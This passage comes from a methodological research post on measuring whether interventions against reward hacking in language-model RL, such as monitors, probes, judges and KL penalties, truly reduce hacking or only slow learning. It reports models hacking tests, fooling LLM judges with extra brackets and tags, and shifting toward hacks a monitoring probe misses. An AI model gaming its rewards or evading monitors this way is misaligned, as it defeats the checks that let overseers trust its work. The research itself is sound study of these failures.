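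For the biographies, they published the average score for each component, so we can calculate the share of learning kept. The table gives this share first for the proportion of claims that Wikipedia supports, and then for the sum of the scores for detail, correctness and quality. The sums omit a small deduction for overly simple sentences.

| Run | Supported claims | K for supported claims | Sum of scores | K for the sum |
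|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.23 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| No-loophole run | 0.49 | 100% | 1.40 | 100% |
| Unmitigated run | 0.11 | −46% | 1.46 | 115% |
| Simple judge | 0.09 | −54% | 1.35 | 88% |
| Improved judge | 0.32 | 35% | 1.27 | 68% |
| Improved probe | 0.11 | −46% | 1.36 | 90% |

The two measures rank the interventions in opposite ways. The sum of the scores shows the improved judge keeping the least learning and the unmitigated run learning more than was available, because the sum still rises when the model invents detail. The supported-claims measure shows that the improved judge is the only intervention that left the model better than it was at the start.

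The improved judge lowered hacking by 86.2 percentage points, which Wong and colleagues describe as full suppression. The model kept about 35% of the available accuracy gain (standard error roughly 5 points). A failure to learn therefore can't fully explain the drop in hacking, but the model learned much less about writing accurate biographies than it would have without the loophole.

The quality score is a real example of the ratio's instability. It rose from 0.47 to 0.54 in the no-loophole run and to 0.55 with the improved judge, so K is 114%. Its standard error is about 36 percentage points even if we treat the starting score as exact, so we can't tell whether the improved judge helped or harmed writing quality.

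### Placebo controls

A monitor provides information about which rollouts are hacks, but it also disturbs training by adding noise to the rewards or removing data from the update. A placebo control keeps the disturbance but removes the information. If hacking falls just as much in the placebo run, the information did not cause the drop.

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The 50% monitor is close to a placebo because it penalizes hacks and honest responses at the same rate, so its penalties carry no information about hacking.

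Comparing the expected rewards for hacking and for honest attempts shows how each monitor changes the incentive to hack. If a monitor has accuracy a and the penalty is 3 points, then on average a hack earns 3.5 − 3a and an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a). With s = 0.35, these formulas reproduce the figures Wong and colleagues calculated for the 90% monitor and give the other rows.

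| Monitor | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt | Advantage of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 | −0.45 |
| 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 50% accurate | 2.00 | 0.05 | 1.95 |

With the 50% monitor, hacks and honest attempts both lose 1.5 points on average, so the gap between their average rewards is the same as without a monitor. But the model learns from a noisier signal. On a problem that the model solves honestly 35% of the time, the random penalties raise the standard deviation of the rewards from 1.43 to 2.07. Because the advantage formula divides by this standard deviation, the average difference between the advantages of correct and incorrect solutions shrinks by about 30%.

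In the experiments, hacking became less common as the accuracy of the simulated monitors rose. If penalties worked only by disturbing training, the 50% monitor should have prevented hacking at least as well as the others, since it penalizes honest responses most often. The information in the labels must therefore have contributed to the reduction. The 50% monitor is less useful for estimating how much a real monitor disturbs training, because it penalizes half of honest responses, while the standard probe flagged about 10% of them in a test before training.

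Setting the two average rewards equal shows that honest work pays better only if

a > 1 − s/2

At a success rate of 35%, the monitor must be more than 82.5% accurate. At the starting model's 12% success rate, it must be more than 94% accurate. For a problem that the model never solves, no imperfect monitor with a 3-point penalty is enough. This may help explain why one of the three runs with a 90% accurate monitor in *Steering RL Training* ended in hacking. The post suggests a penalty of 4 points, which would lower the average reward to −0.10 for a hack and 0.10 for an honest but unsuccessful attempt. Hacking would then earn less than an honest attempt even on the hardest problems, but each false alarm would also subtract more reward.

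A placebo would have been most valuable for the judge in that first round. The judge caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks, but its overall accuracy during training was about 50%. If hacks were rare, it must have flagged about half of the honest responses. A hack would then still earn more than an honest attempt, around 0.80 points compared with 0.05. Yet penalties from this judge gave some protection against hacking, and the models learned significantly less. They may have avoided the hack partly because they were learning less. Penalizing a random half of all rollouts would have tested this explanation directly.

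An intervention that drops rollouts needs to be compared against a run that drops rollouts at random. We could record how many rollouts the monitor drops at each step, then repeat the run with the same seed and drop the same number at random. Matching the rewards of the dropped rollouts would be even better, because a monitor for hacks mostly drops rollouts that earned 3.5 points, and losing 40 of those affects learning more than losing 40 failures. But this matching works only while honest solutions make up a good part of the rewarded rollouts. Once nearly all of them are hacks, dropping rewarded rollouts at random removes hacks almost as reliably as the monitor does.

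Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ran a related comparison in the same coding environment. They assumed that a developer could check only a third of the accepted rollouts against the real tests, and gave every hack these checks found a reward of −2.5. All runs continued for 40 steps from a model that already hacked in 24% of its rollouts, so no run could end up free of hacking merely because the model had never discovered it.

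When Li and colleagues checked the problems with the fewest accepted rollouts first, hacking fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. When they checked problems in random order, with the same penalty and the same budget rule, 36 to 52% of rollouts in the last ten steps were hacks, compared with 53% without any checks. The order matters because a hack has the largest advantage when few other rollouts for the same problem succeed.

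The random checks still penalize only real hacks, so they are not a pure placebo. They do show that heavily penalizing some hacks is not enough to stop hacking. In the first five steps, the targeted checks found more hacks per check (55 to 63%, compared with 44 to 46%), so the two methods did not apply exactly the same number of penalties. But the targeted method needed only about half as many checks over the whole run, so it probably did not succeed by disturbing training more. Li and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy on held-out problems, but this comparison would probably have missed a loss of learning, because accuracy hardly changed in this environment even when hacking was widespread.

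**A lower learning rate.** This control tests whether slower learning alone could explain the result. We would first look for a learning rate at which the no-loophole run ends with the same task performance as the run with the intervention. Then we would train at that rate with the loophole open and no intervention. If hacking disappears here too, we haven't shown that the intervention does more than slow learning. If the model hacks as much as usual, slower learning alone doesn't explain the result.

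Li and colleagues trained in this environment with a learning rate of 1.75 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the rate Wong and colleagues used, and hacking still rose from 24% to 53% in 40 steps when nobody checked the rollouts. The much lower rate did not stop a hack the model had already found from spreading. It might still keep a model from finding the hack in the first place, so the control has to begin from the same starting model as the intervention.

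## Holding the amount of training equal

A control run with a lower learning rate requires a search for the right rate. It is simpler to compare hack rates at the point where the runs with and without the intervention match on one measurable quantity. This can be the number of steps, the number of rollouts, the size of the updates, the KL divergence from the starting model or the proxy reward. Two runs can match on any of these and still have learned very different amounts.

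### Steps and rollouts

Most comparisons so far have given each run the same number of training steps. Wong and colleagues trained every coding run for 400 steps, or about six and a half passes through the training problems. They tuned the training settings once and used them for every intervention. This prevented them from tuning one intervention more carefully than another, but the shared learning rate may still suit some better than others.

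The amount of training per step can vary even within one study. In these runs, the learning rate rises for ten steps and then falls along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, as it usually does, a run planned for 400 steps has a learning rate of zero at step 400, while a run planned for 800 steps is still at about half its peak rate. Over those first 400 steps, the learning rates add up to about 64% more in the longer run.

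The number of distinct examples also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. They compared four passes over 2,000 examples with one pass over 8,000, so the number of updates was the same. The loss was 0.684 with the smaller dataset and 0.655 with the larger one. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the improvement over guessing was about four times as large with the larger dataset.

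When only one of two training runs has a monitor that drops rollouts, we can equalize the number of rollouts the models sample or the number they learn from, but not both. Suppose the monitor drops 64 of the 256 rollouts in each step. If both runs sample 256, the model with the monitor learns from only 192. If we sample extra rollouts for that model until 256 remain, we need about 341 per step, which gives it a third more chances to discover a hack.

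### What happens inside a GRPO group

Even with equal steps and equal rollouts, GRPO can give the same correct answer a very different weight in the two runs, because it scores each rollout against the rest of its group. Take an invented group of 16 rollouts with 12 hacks, 1 correct answer and 3 failures, where passing earns 1 and failing earns 0. If a share p of the group passes, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so every passing rollout has the advantage

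A = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

Here 13 of the 16 answers pass, and the correct answer's advantage is 0.48. If we drop the hacks before computing advantages, one of the remaining four answers passes, and its advantage is 1.73. If we keep the hacks but subtract a penalty that cancels their reward, one of the 16 answers counts as passing.

| Treatment of the hacks | Correct answer | Each failure | Each hack |
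|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 | −2.08 | 0.48 |
| Dropped from the group | 1.73 | −0.58 | – |
| Penalty equal to the reward | 3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Training therefore reinforces the correct answer three and a half to eight times as strongly as before. With the same number of training steps, the model with the intervention may learn to solve this problem faster than the unmitigated model.

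The opposite happens when the group contains no correct answer. If we drop the hacks from a group of 12 hacks and 4 failures, the four remaining rollouts all have a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A penalty that exactly cancels the reward has the same result. A penalty of twice the reward creates a signal, but it gives each failure an advantage of 1.73, so training makes those wrong answers more likely.

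Groups without a correct answer are common on hard problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B solves 20% of problems when given 16 attempts at each, so about four groups in five start out without a correct solution. Once a monitor removes the hacks from such a group, the remaining rollouts can differ in reward only by the half point for code that compiles. Wong and colleagues warn that heavy screening can sharply increase the number of groups with no signal.

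Removing hacks can speed up learning on problems that the model sometimes solves and stop it on problems that it never solves. The net effect depends on how hard the problems are and how common hacking has become. Early in training, removing hacks has little effect either way. For example, in a group with 3 correct answers, 12 failures and 1 hack, dropping the hack raises the advantage of a correct answer only from 1.73 to 2.00.

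### The size of the updates

We could try to match how far each update moves the model's weights. This is less informative than it sounds because the most common optimizers, Adam and its variants, divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Multiplying every reward by the same constant therefore hardly changes training. Gao and colleagues relied on this property when they waited until their experiments had finished to put their reward scores on a common scale.

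If a monitor leaves half of the groups without a signal for the rest of training, the gradient shrinks at first. With Wong and colleagues' settings, the running average would adapt over roughly 100 steps, and the updates would grow back toward their old size. Each step would then move the weights about as far as before, but based on half as many problems. More of that movement would be noise, so two runs could have updates of the same size while one learned much less.

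Some interventions shrink the signal on purpose. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train language models on scores from a reward model and give less weight to rollouts whose scores look unreliable. For each rollout they calculate Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign of the advantage. They then multiply the advantage by

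1 − ε / Δ

where ε sets the strength of the intervention. A rollout with Δ = 2ε keeps half its weight, and one with a very large Δ keeps nearly all of it. Ono and colleagues don't scale the advantages back up afterwards, so the total signal falls.

One control would multiply every advantage by the average of these factors. With Adam, that run should train almost exactly like the unmitigated one, unless the loss also contains a term that doesn't shrink, such as a KL penalty. If the intervention's result differed from the control's, the likely cause would be which rollouts lost weight rather than the total weight lost.

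### Distance from the starting model

For a trained policy π and a starting model π₀, the KL divergence is

KL = E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

averaged over responses y that the trained policy produces. Responses that the starting model would almost never have written add the most.

A large KL doesn't mean that the model has learned a lot. If the starting model does something with probability q, making it do so every time requires a KL of at least log(1/q). Qwen3-4B starts out hacking in 0.09% of responses, so constant hacking would in principle require a KL of only about 7 nats per response (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A change in writing style could produce an equally large KL without affecting hacking or programming.

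Gao and colleagues ran the best-known study of what a model gains and loses as its KL grows. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on human preferences and then optimize a language model against its scores (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the language model on the proxy's score and used the gold score to check whether its responses were really improving. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

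They optimized the responses in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favorite. With d = √KL, these formulas fit the gold score R:

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

R_BoN(d) = d(α − βd)

The coefficients differ between the methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score improves and β how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and d = α/2β for best-of-n. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they were harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats). It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the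 starting point, where its slope is infinite.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the reward and varied its weight. The gold score at any given KL was the same whatever the weight. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to the starting model. They describe its effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping".

A comparison at equal steps could easily hide this, as an example with invented coefficients shows. Let α = 1 and β = 0.4, and suppose the run without a penalty ends at a KL of 100 with a gold score of 0.79, while a run of the same length with a penalty ends at a KL of 25 with a gold score of 1.78. The unpenalized run also scored 1.78 when it passed a KL of 25, so stopping it there would have achieved the same thing with less compute. Comparing only the final scores would make the penalty seem to have more than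 doubled the true quality.

The proxy score would have been misleading too. In the real experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score, so the gap between the two scores grew.

Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default values. PPO itself also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why. So limiting how much the policy changes isn't always equivalent to stopping training early.

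"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns against using KL to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement and for the same amount of over-optimization. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially and barely raise KL. The warning also applies to interventions against hacking. If a model learns to disguise its hacks from a monitor, some of its KL may come from the disguise, while an unmonitored model at the same KL may have changed in other ways.

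There is a theoretical reason to expect little from a KL penalty when the reward is pass or fail. With a penalty of weight λ, the best possible policy is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where r(y) is 1 for an accepted response and 0 otherwise. As *Wrong the Same Way* points out, this multiplies all accepted responses to a problem by the same factor, so hacks make up the same share of them as before training. If the starting model solves a problem 10% of the time and hacks it 2% of the time, a factor of 3 gives 24% correct answers and 5% hacks, and a factor of 20 gives 61% and 12%. In this ideal case, strengthening the penalty reduces hacking only by reducing correct answers in the same proportion. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. In that paper's experiments, the share of hacks drifted above or below its starting value, depending on the settings.

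### Methods that beat the KL penalty

Early stopping can at best match the highest gold score that the unmitigated run reaches during training. A method that exceeds this peak must have changed more than the amount of training. Several later studies report such gains, although they disagree about the KL penalty.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports the original finding. In its experiments, Llama-3.1-8B policies trained against a judge based on Qwen3-14B showed similar reward hacking at every KL weight tested, from 0 to 0.1. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard.

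In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to restrict the policy to responses that the proxy reward model can judge, instead of responses close to the starting model. They trained the reward model to predict both the score and the next token in its own training data. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to any token that this data would make practically impossible. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons between responses without such tokens, but only 58% between responses with them.

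With this regularization, the gold score kept rising at KL distances where the runs with a KL penalty had begun to over-optimize. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing two methods along the KL axis gives weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that Dai and colleagues' method reached the highest gold score of all the methods they tested, including PPO without a penalty, with each of three proxy sizes. Stopping the PPO run early could not have produced that result.

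Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, the best policy after i resets is the same as with a single KL penalty of 1/i the weight, so the resets might have worked only by loosening the penalty. They checked this by trying weaker penalties on a summarization task, and none matched the resets' gold score at the same KL. However, resets take many more gradient steps, so this comparison holds KL equal but not training time.

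Their other method, gradient regularization, penalizes large gradients. The idea is that hacks often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers to general instructions, and the GSM8K figures are accuracies on school mathematics.

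| Task and source of reward | Model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

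In the AlpacaFarm experiment, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, including the one without regularization. The KL penalty still came out 8.6 points ahead, and it was also ahead with the two smaller models. In this setting, the penalty seems to have done more than end training sooner. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because they tuned the strength of each regularizer, while the run without one had no strength to tune.

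On GSM8K, the rule-based check has almost no loopholes, while the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and tags. The KL penalty helped when the judge gave the reward, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by almost eight points under the rule-based check. We would expect this from a method that reduces reward hacking partly by limiting what the model learns. Gradient regularization improved accuracy under both rewards, so reduced learning can't explain its success.

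Ono and colleagues compared their method with Dai and colleagues' regularization, among others, and report that theirs had the highest gold win rate in most settings. These later results make it hard to argue that methods only protect against over-optimization by reducing training. The results are less conclusive about the KL penalty, whose effect varied with the task and the reward, as Gao and colleagues' caveat about hyperparameters suggests it would.

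### Equal proxy reward

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when they compared the two at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL. The proxy score is a natural basis for comparison because training optimizes it. With pass/fail tests, every pass is either a solve or a hack, so less hacking at an equal pass rate must also mean more solving.

Suppose we save checkpoints throughout two runs and compare them where each run first passes the tests on 30% of its problems. If one checkpoint hacks 20% of the problems and the other 5%, the first solves 10% and the second 25%. Learning less can't explain the second checkpoint's lower hacking rate, because it solves more problems. Both runs must use the same problems, because reaching a 30% pass rate takes less learning on an easier set, like the ones Wong and colleagues used in some experiments.

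The main difficulty with matching runs by pass rate is that a successful intervention may leave few useful points of comparison. In the coding environment, hacking usually begins when the model is solving about 35% of the training problems honestly. The unmitigated run's pass rate then climbs well beyond what the model has achieved honestly. A run in which the intervention prevents hacking may never reach a pass rate of 80%, so we could match the two runs only at lower pass rates, where the unmitigated model had barely begun to hack. Matching on the number of tasks solved avoids this problem.

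Runs cannot be matched this way on a reward that already includes a penalty. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hacks, cancels their reward and raises no false alarms. A run with 30% correct answers and 50% hacks then has an average reward of 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.40. A run with 40% correct answers and no hacks has the same average, though the two runs differ much more in hacking than in solve rate. Researchers should instead match runs on the pass rate recorded before the penalty and before the monitor drops any rollouts.

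A KL penalty in the reward causes the same confusion. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a training method that made bad outputs less likely than a baseline did at similar levels of average return. In one set of experiments, the return is the reward minus a KL penalty. The comparison is useful if the goal is a good trade-off between bad outputs and that combined score. But two models with equal returns may have different rewards if the one with the higher reward has also moved further from the starting model.

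When the reward is a continuous score, matching it doesn't hold true quality constant either. Dai and colleagues tested a baseline that holds the proxy reward near a chosen threshold to prevent over-optimization. The proxy reward stayed there, but the gold score kept changing. A single run can therefore pass through several levels of true quality at almost the same proxy reward, and the result of a comparison may depend on which checkpoint we pick.

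Even when two models earn exactly the same pass/fail reward, we can't infer from that why one hacks less. In *Wrong the Same Way*, a very small language model learned single-digit multiplication from a checker that also accepted one particular wrong answer on every problem. After 400 steps, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 had both brought the checker's reward to practically the same maximum. At the lower rate, the average share of accepted answers that were hacks hardly changed during training. At the higher rate, it rose by 60 percentage points, with increases in all ten seeds. No monitor or penalty supplied information about hacking at either rate, so an intervention whose only effect was to make the updates smaller could have produced the same reduction in hacking.

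## Comparing hack rates at equal task performance

A matched-performance comparison compares the hack rates of checkpoints from different runs that solve the same share of tasks, even if one run needed twice as many steps to get there. If one checkpoint hacks less, it is hard to argue that it does so only because it learned less of the intended skill. The comparison can still mislead badly, because a run may pass through the same level of task performance once while improving and again while declining.

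### From checkpoints to a comparison

1. Train each method with several seeds and save checkpoints often, especially around the onset of hacking.
2. Test every checkpoint on tasks kept out of training, with the loophole closed to measure task performance and with it open to measure the hack rate.
3. Within each seed, find every point where task performance crosses a chosen level, and interpolate the hack rate between the checkpoints on either side.
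4. Compare the methods at each level that both reach, and report the levels that only one reaches.

Suppose a seed solves 18% of tasks with 2% hacking at one checkpoint, and 22% with 4% hacking at the next. Linear interpolation gives an estimated hack rate of 3% at 20% task performance. This works if the checkpoints are close together, but the estimate is little more than a guess if hacking goes from rare to dominant between them.

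Detecting a small difference in hack rate also requires many responses. If each checkpoint gives one response to each of Wong and colleagues' 238 held-out problems, the difference between hack rates of 3% and 4% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. We would need roughly 2,700 responses per checkpoint for that one-point difference to be twice its standard error, and more if many of the responses answered the same problems.

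*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) shows how to handle the last step, which is easy to skip. Biddulph and Carroll compared how often a monitor could recognize hacks produced by reinforcement learning and by a method that rewrites a model's instructions instead of its weights. Because the answer depends on how much a model hacks, they grouped the models by hack rate and compared the methods within each group. In one environment, no checkpoint from reinforcement learning hacked less than 20% of the time, so they left reinforcement learning out of the lowest group and explained why, instead of estimating the missing result.

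### Passing the same level twice

The table shows two invented runs of 200 steps each.

| Step | Unmitigated run: tasks solved | Unmitigated run: hack rate | Intervention: tasks solved | Intervention: hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 60 | 20% | 3% | 15% | 1% |
| 100 | 26% | 20% | 17% | 2% |
| 140 | 20% | 70% | 19% | 3% |
| 200 | 14% | 88% | 20% | 4% |

The unmitigated run reaches 20% task performance at step 60, when it hacks in 3% of its responses. It keeps improving for a while, but then hacking displaces honest solutions. By step 140 its task performance is back at 20%, and it hacks in 70% of its responses. The run with the intervention ends at 20% task performance and hacks in 4% of its responses.

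The intervention looks excellent compared with step 140, where an equally capable model hacks far more, but stopping training at step 60 would have produced practically the same model as the intervention in less than a third of the time.

Both comparisons are correct, but we need the one with step 60 to tell reduced hacking from reduced learning. The comparison with step 140 shows that a model can solve 20% of tasks and still hack constantly, so limited ability alone doesn't explain the low hack rate under the intervention. However, the rate could still be low because this run hasn't got as far in its training. The comparison with step 60 shows whether the intervention achieved anything that a developer couldn't have achieved by stopping training earlier.

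The early-stopped result can be defined for any level of task performance P. If the unmitigated run solves a share s(t) of tasks at step t and has hack rate h(t), then

E(P) = the lowest h(t) among all steps with s(t) ≥ P

is the best that early stopping could have done without falling below P. Here E(20%) is 3%, so the intervention's 4% gives no sign of a real reduction. If it had reached 26% with 4% hacking, it would have beaten early stopping clearly, because E(26%) is 20%. Reaching 30% with little hacking would also be good evidence, since the unmitigated run never gets there at all.

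Any study that reports a matched comparison should include E(P), even if it focuses mainly on what happens after long training. Without E(P), readers can't tell whether the runs were matched before or after hacking took over.

### How hacking displaces solving

In Khalifa and colleagues' number game, true reward changed when hacking began in all four models they examined for this. It levelled off in the two models that hacked without prior fine-tuning, and it fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which began to hack only after fine-tuning on contaminated examples. A run passes the same level of true reward twice only if true reward falls, so the problem doesn't arise in every run.

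These measurements don't show how much ability the models lost, because the loophole was open at the time. Wu and Tang closed the loophole before measuring performance and still found a large loss. After training with no intervention, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its responses and solved 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems, whereas it solved 15.2% after training without a loophole. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in 78.9% of its responses and solved 1.9% of the problems, compared with 6.8% after training without a loophole.

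Phi-4-mini probably kept some of its coding skill after the unmitigated run, since it still solved 57.3% of HumanEval problems, compared with 68.2% after the run without a loophole. The much steeper loss on LeetCode suggests that the model had stopped making serious attempts at the kind of problem where hacking had been rewarded.

The same rise and fall can occur when the reward comes from a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. When training continued far beyond the point where accuracy stopped improving, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the drop. But correctness does not fall in every run that contains hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* compares three setups that all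 start with some hacks. Correctness falls from the beginning in one, falls only later in another, and rises throughout in the third.

Displacement also affects runs with an intervention. Wu and Tang's method lowers a rollout's reward when the model's internal activity suggests that it is taking a shortcut. With the more effective version, Phi-4-mini hacked in 24.9% of its responses and solved 12.0% of problems. When there was no loophole, the model solved 15.0% with the method and slightly more without it. The method itself therefore did little harm to learning, and the remaining hacks probably account for most of the three-point gap. An earlier checkpoint from the same run might have solved just as much with less hacking, so comparisons should allow early stopping both with and without the intervention.

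Wu and Tang report only final results, so we can't calculate E(12%) for their unmitigated run. This could matter because hacking dipped between about steps 10 and 25. They note that the model solved few problems during that period, so it may never have reached 12%, but we can't tell from the published figures.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B happen to include an exact match in task performance. The weaker version of the method and an alternative that suppresses the shortcut signal while the model writes both ended with 3.0% of problems solved, with hack rates of 47.8% and 53.4% respectively. Both models finished far below the 6.8% they could have learned to solve without a loophole, so hacking had already prevented much of the task learning in both runs. We can't conclude that the same difference would appear between models that reach 3.0% while still improving at the task.

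### Is early stopping a fair competitor?

An intervention can look much better than the end of a long run while doing no more than early stopping would, as with the KL penalty. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) shows how well an early-stopped run can do on a different side effect, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned language models on this task, saved checkpoints throughout 40 training steps, and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than the same model trained on secure code.

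Seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned by this measure. On average, their last safe checkpoints already had 93% of the task performance that full training would produce. In this setting, a mitigation that kept 90% of task learning would do worse than early stopping, even though it would look impressive compared with the final checkpoint.

Early stopping doesn't always work this well. In two runs, the models became less truthful as soon as they began to learn the task, and the last safe checkpoints had gained only 5.9% and 0% of the available performance. When the researchers trained models to give reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after 38.6% of the task learning on average, and no run kept 90% of its performance by stopping before then. An intervention can improve on early stopping much more when the model develops the skill and the side effect at the same time.

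The early-stopped run also has an unfair advantage, because we choose the stopping point in hindsight. For the model Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. Someone who chose step 24 based on the first run would have trained the second for too long. The onset of reward hacking also varies between seeds. A more realistic test would choose the stopping step on some seeds and apply it to others.

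Even then, the developer must notice hacking to choose a step. If nobody knows about the loophole, the developer can't detect hacking from the training reward, which keeps rising. An intervention that only matches E(P) may therefore still be useful if it works without anyone knowing about the loophole, but its results would not be evidence that it did more than hold back training.

### Lucky seeds and typical seeds

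Matching on performance creates its own statistical problem. Suppose we train ten seeds per method and compare hack rates at 25% task performance. In two of the seeds, the order of the problems suits the model by chance. The model quickly learns to program, and hacks in only 5% of its responses when it reaches 25% task performance. In the other eight, it hacks in 40% of its responses at that level.

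Without an intervention, all ten seeds reach 25% task performance, and their average hack rate there is 33%. Suppose an intervention slows learning but doesn't change how much each seed hacks at a given level of task performance. Only the two lucky seeds reach 25% before training ends, so the average hack rate with the intervention is 5%. The apparent reduction of 28 points comes entirely from excluding the eight seeds that didn't reach 25%.

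These numbers are invented, but a link between learning quickly and hacking less is plausible. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, their models went back to hacking sooner. For the same reason, a seed that happens to produce many correct solutions early could avoid hacking for longer.

Statisticians call task performance in such a comparison a post-treatment variable, because the treatment being tested can change it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the danger with a civics course meant to increase voter turnout. Schools assign students to the course at random, and researchers later compare turnout only among students with little interest in politics. If the course raises interest, the students who remain uninterested after taking it are harder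 to reach than the uninterested students who never took it. The course could then appear to reduce turnout even if it made no one less likely to vote.

Montgomery and colleagues show that this bias can be any size and go in either direction. Of the 75 experimental studies they reviewed from three leading political science journals, 35 had selected on or adjusted for something the treatment could have affected. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing groups at equal values of a post-treatment variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. Its example is a treatment that saves weak patients, which makes the treated survivors weaker on average. Similarly, an intervention that speeds up learning could bring unlucky seeds up to the chosen performance level, and would then appear to increase hacking.

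Montgomery and colleagues advise against conditioning on such variables. When matching performance, we can follow most of this advice by comparing complete training procedures instead of selected runs. For example, we can train every seed without the intervention and stop at step 60, and train every seed with the intervention and stop at step 200. If we fix both stopping steps beforehand, we don't exclude any seeds and the comparison is an ordinary experiment.

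We can run a few pilot seeds to find the steps where each method's average performance reaches the level of interest. Then we run new seeds and average all their hack rates at those steps. In the example with the lucky seeds, the average performance under the intervention would probably never reach 25%, so we would report that instead of calculating a reduction in hacking from two runs. The interpolated results for each seed are still worth publishing, because an average hack rate of 50% could mean that every seed hacks half the time, or that half the seeds always hack and the rest never do.

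We also need to choose the performance levels before seeing the hack rates, because otherwise it is too easy to pick whichever level makes the intervention look best. The starting model and the no-loophole run give a sensible range. For example, if the starting model solves 12% of tasks and the no-loophole run ends at 24%, we might choose 16%, 20% and 24%.

Selecting a checkpoint and measuring it on the same tasks introduces another bias, because the selection favors checkpoints that got lucky on those tasks. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this bias for ordinary accuracy. Picking the best-scoring checkpoint appeared to raise accuracy by 1.33 percentage points on the half of the tasks used for selection, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. E(P) can be biased in the same way, since it takes the lowest of many noisy hack rates.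 We should choose the best stopping point on one set of tasks and measure its hack rate on another.

The complete curves of hacking and task performance over training are still needed, because they show which side of the peak each match lies on and sometimes how a result came about. When Wong and colleagues penalized their model with a probe, it first used hacks that the probe already tended to miss. It did not learn to shift its internal activity away from what the probe detects until hacking had become dominant. The final checkpoints alone would not have shown this order.

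### Which run should represent a method?

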